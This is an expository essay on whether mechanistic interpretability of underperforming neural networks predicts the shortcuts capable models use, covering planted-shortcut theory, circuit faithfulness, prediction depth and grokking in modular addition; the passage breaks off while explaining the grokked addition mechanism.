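# Does interpreting an underperforming model reveal the shortcuts a capable model would use?

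## What the question means and what would count as an answer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside the network to recover the rule it follows, which nobody wrote down. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. By the paper's definition, researchers understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

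Much of this work uses networks that don't perform very well, partly because small networks take less compute to train and are easier to analyse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that researchers can reconstruct fairly completely what small models learn from mathematical or algorithmic tasks, whereas work on large models often covers only a narrow range of behaviour. Researchers also study checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to see a rule as it forms.

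People who interpret an underperforming model usually hope to learn something about better models. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) names the assumption behind that hope the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks consistently find canonical solutions to a given task. Work on a single small model may carry over directly to the models people care about if the hypothesis is true, but the field may be wasting a good deal of effort if it is false.

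The doubt is strongest when the network under study performs its task poorly. Here, a weak model is one with low accuracy on the task in question, and a capable model is one with high accuracy on the same task. A weak model still follows some rule, presumably a crude one, and the question is whether a capable model follows it too.

### Why a weak model might mislead

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger, describes a theory Olah held when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah's theory was that very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret, while somewhat bigger ones are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. More powerful models, he argued, have clearer concepts. His example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.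 If he is right, someone studying a middling network may be cataloguing confusions that a better network doesn't have.

The theory has held up poorly as a general law about how readable models are. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine image networks with accuracies from about 60% to 85% and found little to no difference in their interpretability. On one of its two measures, the more accurate networks were slightly less interpretable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that the messy middle exists in language models. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he points out that one-layer versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, are easier to interpret than large ones.

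A small network can be fully interpretable yet follow a rule that no better network uses. But a model with low accuracy can still be informative. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the predictions of small models could correlate highly with those of large ones even where the small models did no better than random guessing, as on HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense. This correlation doesn't show whether the small and large models compute their predictions in the same way.

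### Shortcuts and the inputs that expose them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can label them quite well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The core feature is the property that determines the correct answer, in this case the animal. A conflict example is an input on which the shortcut and the core feature give different answers, such as a cow on a beach or an empty meadow. Text classifiers also use shortcuts; Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* mentions models that treat negation words as a sign that two sentences contradict each other.

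A heuristic is a simple rule that is right for only some inputs. For example, "horns mean cow" works for some cattle and misses the rest, though it does use a feature of the animal itself. A network that combines many such rules can reach high accuracy without any single general method. So finding heuristics in a weak model does not show that a capable model works differently, because the capable model may just have more of them.

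Ordinary test scores are a poor way to tell which rule a model has learned, as Geirhos and colleagues show with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to use location. At least two other rules would have fitted the training data equally well, one based on shape and the other on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score the same on test pictures that follow the training pattern. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have learned the location rule, so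 a shortcut available to one kind of network may be unavailable to another.

### What accuracy can settle

Suppose a grass rule labels 90% of a test set correctly and a capable model labels 98% correctly. Out of 100 pictures, the grass rule fails on 10 and the model fails on 2. Even if both of the model's mistakes are among those 10 pictures, it gets the other 8 right, so it cannot be relying on grass alone. In general, if the shortcut has accuracy *a* and the model has a higher accuracy *b*, the model must be right on at least (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the inputs where the shortcut fails, which is 0.08/0.10, or 80%, in this example.

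It may still use grass on the other 90 pictures. For instance, it could rely on the background only when the animal is hard to make out. To find out, a researcher would have to alter those pictures, say by pasting the same cows onto sand, and see whether the answers change. The bound also weakens quickly as accuracy falls. A model at 91% could be right on as few as 1 of the 10 conflict examples, and a model at 90% or below could be wrong on all 10.

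All of this depends on the test set containing conflict examples. If every cow in it stands on grass and no other animal does, the grass rule scores 100%, so a perfect score cannot rule out that the capable model relies on grass alone.

### How the model came to be weak

A network can be bad at a task because its training stopped early, it is too small, or it saw too little data. These causes support different inferences. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) identifies a particular model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, which makes the differences between these causes easier to see.

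An early checkpoint shares all of these with the finished model. It is the same network earlier in training, so a researcher can follow a given part through later checkpoints. Even so, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to another. Different components can come to run the same algorithm, a mechanism can take on a new function, and some structures disappear.

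A smaller model has a different architecture from the larger one, and the larger one is not derived from it, so only universality connects them. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge, and they find less support for the strong form. The small model may also lack the ability altogether. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how a large language model answers multiple-choice questions, but a model with 7 billion weights could not do the task, so it had no mechanism for the task to study. Models can also change abruptly with size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports that within one family of language models, Qwen2.5, the machinery for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck above a critical size.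 Someone extrapolating smoothly from the smaller models would probably have missed that.

A model trained on too little data may have ample capacity to learn the right rule but no evidence for it. Whether a better model would use the same shortcut then depends on what the extra data contains. Geirhos and colleagues stress that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset merely grows by some orders of magnitude. With ten times as many photographs of cows on grass, grass is still as useful a clue as before, so the data-starved model's shortcut is a reasonable forecast of what the better model will use. The forecast becomes doubtful if the added photographs include a decent number of cows on beaches, because grass is then a less useful clue.

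### Looking inside

Conflict examples show which rule determines the network's output, but researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out whether it still computes the other rule.

A model's mechanism on a task is the internal computation that produces its answers. Researchers usually describe it as a circuit, a small set of connected components that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task. In a transformer, these components are typically attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position.

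The basic tool is ablation. The researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average over many inputs, and watches what happens to the output. Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one that the network had on a different input. Take two pictures of the same cow, one on grass and one on sand. If copying one component's state from the sand picture into the run on the grass picture makes the network stop answering "cow", that component carries information about the background, and the answer depends on it. Barez and colleagues express the effect as a subtraction:

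effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run)

where *M* is a score such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

To test a whole circuit, researchers do the reverse and knock out everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit then reproduces alone. A common version is

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

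where *m* is the average score and "nothing" means that every component is knocked out. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the full model on average.

That average hides how poorly a circuit can reproduce the model's errors, which is a serious problem for the study of weak models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, for the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, but when the model chose the wrong name, the circuit gave the same answer only 15.2% of the time. Across four circuits, agreement ranged from 97.3% to 99.5% on the model's correct answers and from 11.4% to 41.7% on its errors.

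The rarity of errors can't fully explain why the circuits reproduced correct answers better than wrong ones. On a set of hard science questions, a version of Google's Gemma-2 was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the correct choices and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Near-ties may explain part of the gap, because models tend to err when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can tip the choice either way. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the gap on the name task remained.

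The errors had a cause that could be found. Adding 63 attention-head positions to the hand-built circuit raised its share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, and lowered the figure for correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. A crude rule is visible mainly in the mistakes it causes, so a researcher who finds a highly faithful circuit in a weak model may have described the part that works and left out the shortcut.

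Unusual inputs cause a similar problem for explanations that simplify a model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of small transformers matched the originals less closely on data that differed systematically from ordinary data. Conflict examples differ in this way, so an explanation of a shortcut needs testing on them too.

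### Four fates of an early rule

Suppose researchers have found that a grass detector drives a weak model's answers. Four things could have happened to that rule in a capable model.

| Fate | What has happened | Answers on conflict examples | What interventions show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The rule still drives answers | Follow the shortcut | Ablating the grass detector changes these answers |
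| Overridden | The network still computes the rule, but something outweighs it | Follow the core feature | Ablating the stronger mechanism brings the shortcut's answers back |
| Reused | The rule has become part of a later mechanism | Follow the core feature | Ablating the grass detector damages correct answers, even on conflict examples |
| Replaced | The rule is gone | Follow the core feature | Patching finds no trace of it, and ablating the newer mechanism does not bring it back |

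Test scores cannot show whether a rule has been overridden, reused or replaced. The difference matters because an overridden rule could resurface on an unusual input where the stronger mechanism fails, while a replaced one could not. Grokking, the sudden late rise in test accuracy that researchers have studied in small networks trained on arithmetic, seems to end in replacement. Replacement is the hardest of the three to establish, because an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a rule is gone. When researchers disable the main heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, backup heads copy them instead. A spare grass detector could likewise hide the loss of the first.

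A model can also replace a rule on some inputs and keep it on others. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that a model can perform one task with several mechanisms, which emerge separately in training and handle different parts of the text. The paper's explanation is that training rewards average performance. A rule that is approximately right most of the time gets reinforced, and its success reduces the pressure to develop a better one. A better mechanism may appear later for the parts of the task that need it, while the model keeps using the old rule elsewhere. This is the possibility that the 98% score left open, with a new mechanism for the 10 conflict examples and the old rule for the other 90. The paper contrasts it with reuse, in which a later mechanism uses information that an earlier one brought out.

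These experiments require the researcher to recognise the same rule in both models. This is often manageable between checkpoints of one training run, but it is difficult between separately trained models, because attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer and the third head in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Trott proposes five respects in which two mechanisms might correspond: their function, when they appear in training, how deep they sit in the network, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. A match in function is the minimum, and it is probably the one that matters for forecasting shortcuts, because a larger model that detects grass and pushes the answer towards "cow" is using the shortcut wherever in the network this happens.

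Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict, which suggests that a convincing positive answer would use the weak model's rule to predict the capable model's mistakes. A researcher would extract the rule from the weak model and, before examining the capable one, write down which conflict examples the rule gets wrong and what answer it gives on each. The capable model should then make those mistakes more often than expected from its general error rate, and ablating the corresponding components should remove them. If the mistakes never appear, the capable model may still use the rule on inputs where it gives the right answer, so the researcher would have to break the pattern on those inputs too before concluding that the capable model had dropped the rule.

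## Theory and experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can recognise the same rule in two models far more easily if they planted it themselves. In a planted-shortcut experiment, they build training data with a known core feature and a known shortcut, and choose how often the two agree. Most of these experiments follow one network through training, so an early checkpoint serves as the weak model and a late one as the capable model.

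### Why simple rules come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. It follows largely from gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The network quickly learns patterns that reduce the error as soon as a few weights move, but takes only tiny early steps towards patterns that help only once many weights have moved together.

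One way to define "simple" precisely is by the statistics of the data. The most basic is the class mean, the average of all inputs with a given label, which for photographs of ships might be a bluish blur. Covariance measures how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics describe patterns among three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*, found that image networks rely on means and covariances at first and use higher-order statistics only later. Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this with artificial images that matched the low-order statistics of real classes but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these images well early in training and less well later. Belrose and colleagues also found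 signs of this order in language models, where the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of words and short word sequences.

The later decline shows that low-order statistics no longer settle the answers on those images. The network may still compute them.

Patterns that account for much of the variation in the data also have an early advantage in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) used images of handwritten digits in which 0 to 4 were usually red and 5 to 9 usually green. Colour explained 25.4% of the variance in these images, and the digit class explained 16.6%. The paper's analysis of a simple network suggests that it first learns along the directions in which the inputs vary most, which here carry colour. This may partly explain why colours and backgrounds are such common shortcuts.

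### A theorem about the first rule

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that the first rule a network learns can persist past the point when the network would normally have learned the core feature, so it is not necessarily a brief phase.

In their setup, each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever that number's value. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a share *c* of the examples, called the conflict examples. All the other numbers are noise. The means of the two classes differ only in the third number, while XOR appears only in the covariance of the first two, so the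 order in which models learn these statistics suggests that they will learn the shortcut first.

The network has a single hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, and the network combines the results using a further set of weights. Training uses a fresh batch of random examples at every step. For one neuron, let *s* be the size of its weight on the shortcut and *k* the size of its weight in the XOR direction. Early in training, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each step changes them by roughly

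change in *s* ≈ *η*(*s* + *θ*)

change in *k* ≤ *η*(*k* + *θ*/√*d*)

where *η* is the step size and *θ* is the scale of the starting weights. Both weights grow like bank balances earning similar interest, but the regular deposits into the shortcut's account are about √*d* times as large. With 10,000 input numbers, that is a factor of 100.

So far the core feature has only lagged behind the shortcut. In the next phase, which takes up most of the training run, the shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. The network now gets nearly all examples right with growing confidence, and examples it already gets right barely change its weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the growth of *k* shrinks exponentially as this confidence rises.

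Their theorem describes the network after roughly log(*d*)/*η* steps, which is about how long XOR takes to learn without a shortcut. The network is then right on almost all examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on almost all conflict examples. Its accuracy on conflict examples tends to zero as *d* grows. Random guessing would give 50%, so the network is following the shortcut and has not merely failed to learn XOR. In terms of the four fates, the network has kept the rule. A researcher who found the shortcut soon after training began would have correctly predicted the network's behaviour at the end of the run.

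The proof requires the share of conflict examples to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log(*d*) as *d* grows. A network trained on such data would have nearly perfect accuracy on an ordinary test set. The theorem also covers training only up to a particular moment. It shows that the shortcut delays learning of the core feature beyond the usual time, but not how long the delay lasts or whether the network ever learns XOR.

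LaBonte and Muthukumar rely mainly on simulations for the case where the share of conflict examples is fixed. They trained networks of ten neurons on inputs of 100 numbers. When conflict examples were common enough, several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The shortcut weights rose, then shrank, but did not disappear. Neurons with large XOR weights had small shortcut weights and vice versa, so the network had split into two subnetworks. The XOR subnetwork had more neurons when conflict examples were more common.

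They also derive a formula for an idealised single neuron that has already learned the shortcut. The XOR weight catches up with the shortcut weight after a time

*t* = log(√*g* / *k*₀) / (2*c*(1 − *c*)*g*), with *g* = log((1 − *c*)/*c*)

where *k*₀ is the XOR weight at the start and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Taking *k*₀ = 0.01, the formula gives the following delays.

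| Share of conflict examples | Time until the core feature catches up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

Making conflict examples ten times rarer makes the wait about five to seven times as long. The formula ignores interactions between neurons and has not been proved for whole networks. But if it is roughly right, predicting whether a better model will go beyond an early shortcut requires knowing how often the training data contradicts that shortcut and how long the better model will train.

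### How simplicity and strength change the delay

The XOR setup has one fixed shortcut and one fixed core feature, but in *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built a dataset in which they could vary the difficulty of both. Their inputs are again lists of +1s and −1s, and many of their features are parities. A parity is the product of a chosen set of the numbers, so its value depends on whether the set contains an even or odd number of −1s. Knowing all but one of the numbers gives no information about the product. This makes long parities hard to learn, and the initial pull towards a parity weakens by a factor of about √*n* for each number added to it, where *n* is the length of the input. In a typical experiment, the shortcut was a parity of 4 numbers and the core feature was a parity of 10 others.

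Their other family of features, called staircases, adds up products of increasing length: the first number, the first two multiplied together, the first three, and so on. The label depends on whether the total is negative. Learning the short products helps the network learn the longer ones, and the learning curves look more like those on real data.

They trained two-layer networks with 100 neurons on a stream of fresh examples and measured how long each took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy on a balanced test. They repeated most of these runs 30 times. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed the network down. The delay depended little on how often the shortcut agreed with the label until agreement reached about 80%, and then it rose steeply. Even with 99% agreement,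 the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

A short calculation explains much of the delay. Suppose part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the rest has learned nothing. The network then gives the shortcut's answer with confidence 1 − *c*. On the examples where the shortcut is right, a share 1 − *c* of the total, the remaining error is *c*. On the conflict examples, a share *c* of the total, the remaining error is 1 − *c*. Each group therefore contributes *c*(1 − *c*) to the pull towards the core feature, or 2*c*(1 − *c*) together. With no correlation between shortcut and label, *c* is one half and the total is also one half. Dividing the two gives

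relative pull towards the core feature = 4*c*(1 − *c*)

This is 0.64 when the shortcut agrees with the label on 80% of examples, 0.36 at 90% and only 0.04 at 99%. These values roughly match the pattern of an effect that is mild at first and then steep. A simpler shortcut does more damage because the network learns it sooner, so the weaker pull applies for longer.

The network's eventual success at 99% agreement depended on fresh data. When Qiu and colleagues instead trained on a fixed set of parity examples, many runs ended with little reliance on the core feature, and the outcome varied widely with the random starting weights. With a limited dataset, a network can probably memorise the few conflict examples, which removes the only evidence against the shortcut. Training longer on the same data may therefore not have the same effect as adding more data.

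On parities, the networks learned the shortcut before the core feature, but on staircases they learned parts of both at the same time. An early staircase checkpoint therefore reflects a mixture of the two features, which complicates methods such as Just Train Twice that use an early model's mistakes to find conflict examples.

### Whether the network forgets the shortcut

A network that answers conflict examples correctly may have replaced the shortcut, or it may still represent the shortcut but override it. To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained a new linear classifier to predict the shortcut from the last hidden layer. When the shortcut agreed with the label on around 60% of examples, it faded as the network learned the core feature. When agreement was high, the classifier could still detect the shortcut after long training, and the output weights attached to it remained large. Penalising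 large weights during training did not remove it.

It may seem odd for a network to keep a worse rule when it has a perfect one, but the training loss rewards confidence as well as correctness. Let *K* be the strength of the core feature's contribution to the output and *S* the strength of the shortcut's. They add up to *K* + *S* when the two agree and partly cancel to *K* − *S* when they conflict, so the average loss is

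(1 − *c*) log(1 + e^−(*K* + *S*)) + *c* log(1 + e^−(*K* − *S*))

If *K* is larger than *S*, every answer is right. A positive *S* still lowers the loss, because it raises confidence on the many examples where the shortcut agrees with the correct answer and lowers it only on the few where it doesn't. With 10% conflict examples, the best value of *S* is about 2.2 before the network has learned anything about the core feature. Qiu and colleagues write that this optimum would fall to zero if *K* could grow without limit, but minimising their formula gives about 1.1, half the starting value. The case for expecting the network to keep the shortcut is therefore stronger than they suggest. With 40% conflict examples, the optimum falls from about 0.4 to 0.2, so keeping the shortcut helps little.

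These small networks therefore override a strong shortcut and come closer to replacing a weak one. Their output is a sum over neurons, and the shortcut neurons kept substantial weights in that sum, so deleting the core neurons should bring back the shortcut's answers. Reading a feature from a hidden layer wouldn't be enough to show this, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

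This argument depends on different neurons handling the two features. In the Boolean networks, Qiu and colleagues could check this directly from the weights. Nearly all the neurons that learned the shortcut kept representing it, and other neurons learned the core feature. In image networks, they had to infer the split by fitting a separate classifier for each feature and counting the neurons each one relied on. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they counted 135 neurons for the bird, 72 for the background and 6 for both. Removing the shared neurons lowered the bird classifier's score from 0.834 to 0.779.

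Li and colleagues report a similar split on the coloured digits, with three of 32 neurons for the digit class and one for colour. However, their method penalised using many neurons, so it would tend to find small groups regardless. The image results also cover only the last hidden layer, and the two features may well share computation in earlier layers.

Separate subnetworks may also explain why a small model might get stuck on a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues calculate that, under certain conditions, training does not push a neuron committed to the shortcut towards the core feature. The network then has to learn the core feature with its remaining neurons, and a very small network may not have enough. In that case, its shortcut would be a poor guide to what a larger network does on the same data.

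### A model in which the core feature comes to dominate

Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population, to ask which feature dominates in the long run. They treat each training example as a player that can push the weights mainly towards either the core subnetwork or the shortcut subnetwork. Its payoff is the resulting fall in the network's error on that example. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the core strategy has the highest payoff if every example adopts it, but the shortcut strategy is safer in a mixed population.

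The outcome then depends on how the examples are grouped. If every training step uses the whole dataset, each example is matched against the population average, and the safer shortcut strategy takes over. Ordinary training uses small random batches, some of which happen to contain several core-strategy examples. These examples do well together, and their strategy spreads until it takes over the population.

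The XOR theorem also uses random batches and reaches the opposite result, that the shortcut wins, but it describes a limited period of training with almost no conflict examples, while Li and colleagues describe what happens as training continues indefinitely. They also assume that the network contains separate core and shortcut subnetworks, so they do not explain how a core subnetwork begins to form. They acknowledge that if a network learns too much of the shortcut early on, this may be very hard to reverse.

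Their experiment gives the theory only modest support. On coloured digits where colour matched the label 90% of the time, training on the whole dataset at once gave 97.10% test accuracy, and training in batches of 128 gave 98.06%. A pure colour rule would score 90%. By the bound from the previous section, the first network, which should have favoured the shortcut, must still have been right on at least 71% of the conflict examples, and the second on at least 81%. Training in batches seems to have affected how much the network relied on colour more than which feature it mainly used.

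The effect of noise is probably more useful for studying weak models. Adding random noise to the digit images strengthened the shortcut, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a colour rule cannot fit the conflict examples, so the network fits them by memorising their noise. The training error then falls without the network learning the digits any better. So two models could reach the same training accuracy while one relies much more heavily on the shortcut.

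### The core feature inside a model that uses the shortcut

A network can also contain the core feature before it makes much use of it. The best-known evidence comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took networks that relied on shortcuts, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on data balanced so that the shortcut was useless. The retrained networks matched the best specialised methods on several benchmarks. A last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so the frozen layers must already have contained a usable version of the core feature.

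Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer of their parity networks on balanced data largely disconnected the shortcut subnetwork. The average output weight fell from 1.53 to 0.57 for core neurons and from 0.97 to 0.01 for shortcut neurons, so the ratio of core to shortcut weight rose from 1.6 to 57. Retraining on the original data, with the shortcut intact, raised the ratio only to 3.6.

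Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, reached a similar result with a different method. They divided four kinds of image network into six consecutive blocks and trained some blocks on data with a planted shortcut and others on clean data. The shortcuts were a digit stamped in the corner of the picture, the background in Waterbirds, and a person's gender in a task about hair colour. They then measured how much of the extra error on clean test pictures came from each part of the network.

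With the more common version of each shortcut, giving clean data to the last layer alone removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error. For example, the stamped digit raised the error rate of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 4.3% to 25.3%, and giving the last layer clean data removed about 16 of those 21 percentage points. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the last layer forgetting the core feature. The earlier blocks had therefore kept most of what was needed to use that feature.

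In the reverse experiment, the first five blocks received clean data and only the last layer received the shortcut. Almost none of the extra error appeared for the stamped digit or the bird backgrounds, because the last layer can rely on a shortcut only if earlier blocks have learned to represent it. The networks mostly encoded the stamped digit in their early and middle blocks but gender in the later ones, and no single block accounted for the whole effect. The dataset and the type of network together explained over 80% of the variation in where the shortcut was encoded, so researchers shouldn't expect a shortcut to be at the same depth in different networks.

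Pretraining complicates this evidence. Tsoy and Konstantinov's main results, like most results on Waterbirds, come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such networks often represent the core feature well before they are trained on data with the shortcut. According to Qiu and colleagues, networks that start from random weights fail to learn the core feature on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining on a pretrained network may therefore show only that the network retained features from pretraining. The Boolean networks started from random weights, so they are better evidence that a core feature can develop while a shortcut is present.

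Someone interpreting a weak model cannot tell from a wrong answer on a conflict example whether the model lacks the core feature or gives it too little weight. Analyzing only what drives the answers would miss the feature that a better version of the same network would rely on.

### Prediction depth and the early signs of a shortcut

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier for the model to learn than the core feature. They measure difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer, they classify an input by comparing its internal representation with those of labelled examples and taking the label of its nearest neighbours. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes.

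They tested the claim with pictures made of two images stacked like the halves of a domino. The bottom image was the core feature and the top image was the shortcut, and the two always agreed in training. After training a ResNet-18, they tested it with the top image blanked out.

| Core image (mean depth) | Shortcut image (mean depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.95% |
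| Clothing (3.9) | Digit (2.2) | 50.75% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 98.30% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Digit (2.2) | 50.48% |
| Digit (2.2) | Aeroplane or car (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78% |

The shortcut and the core feature never conflicted in the training data, so a rule based on either one fitted it perfectly. The network learned the core feature well whenever the shortcut was harder. When the shortcut was easier, the network did no better than guessing in two of the three cases, and the result varied widely between runs in the third.

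The low scores are convincing evidence that the network had not learned to use the core image. The high scores are weaker evidence that it ignored the shortcut, because a network can do well when the top image is blank and still use that image when it is present. Murali and colleagues could have checked this by putting in a top image from the wrong class. A shortcut that doesn't reduce final accuracy may also slow training, given the delays that Qiu and colleagues found with shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature.

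Murali and colleagues also claim that early training reveals harmful shortcuts. They study one that arose by itself in hospital data rather than being planted. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays of patients with the condition show a drain. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs had a 94% chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one when the patients with the condition had drains, and a 74% chance when they did not.

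After the first pass through the training data, many of the X-rays already had prediction depths of around 4 or 40 in a 121-layer network. Heat maps suggested that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant marks. These two groups stayed about the same size for the rest of training, while a third group at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder examples. The network seems to have kept a shortcut for some inputs while it learned something else for others, although the rule behind a group could have changed even if the group's size didn't.

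A low prediction depth alone cannot identify a shortcut, because an easy core feature would also produce a low depth. Murali and colleagues treat a low depth as suspicious when the task is hard even for experts, as detecting a collapsed lung is for radiologists. That judgement depends on knowledge of the task, so it would be harder to make for a task that nobody understands well.

### What planted shortcuts cannot show about natural ones

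Planted shortcuts usually occupy their own part of the input, such as a third number, a stamped digit or the top half of a picture. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts and core features may overlap in real data. For example, a horn detector is a crude way to find cows, but a better model might use the same detector as part of a fuller description of the animal. The usual designs allow little reuse of this kind, because the network can't build the core feature from the shortcut. They may therefore make separate subnetworks look more common, and reuse rarer, than they are. The staircase features give a hint of reuse, since the network builds long products from short ones, but there the short products are part of the core feature itself.

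According to Qiu and colleagues, the popular test datasets also have unusually easy shortcuts, which makes the shortcut phase look more distinct than it may be elsewhere. On their harder features, the two kinds of learning overlapped. A researcher who examines an early checkpoint on a natural task might therefore find pieces of several rules and be unable to tell which will last.

The formulas for the delay depend on the share of conflict examples, which the experimenter sets in a planted dataset. In natural data, someone has to recognise the shortcut before they can count the examples that contradict it. There may also be many shortcuts, and an example that contradicts one may still fit another. For example, a photograph of a cow on a beach contradicts the grass rule, but if the cow is wearing a bell, a network can still label the photograph correctly by detecting the bell instead of the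 animal.

These experiments mostly vary the data and the length of training. They are therefore informative about models that are weak because training stopped early, and to some extent about models that saw too little data, but much less about models that are weak because they are small. It is plausible that a small network runs out of neurons for the core feature, but this idea comes from a calculation about an idealised network. Testing it would require training networks of many sizes on the same planted shortcut.

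## Small networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers can choose which rules a network can learn by planting shortcuts, but they often don't know the internal steps that compute each rule. In small networks trained on arithmetic, they have worked out those steps almost completely and traced them back through training. These networks first memorise a table of answers, which, like a shortcut, fits the training examples but fails elsewhere. The table isn't quite a shortcut because it doesn't rely on any pattern in the data.

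### A network that memorises first

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It had one layer, with four attention heads followed by an MLP block of 512 neurons, and it represented each number by a list of 128 values called an embedding.

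The network soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is called grokking. In these experiments, networks grokked only when trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, or with some similar pressure towards small weights.

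### How the finished network adds

The finished network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called a frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Multiples of 113 don't affect the sum, and on the circle they only add full turns, which leave the position unchanged.

The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention heads and the MLP block combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

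cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The output weights then give every candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

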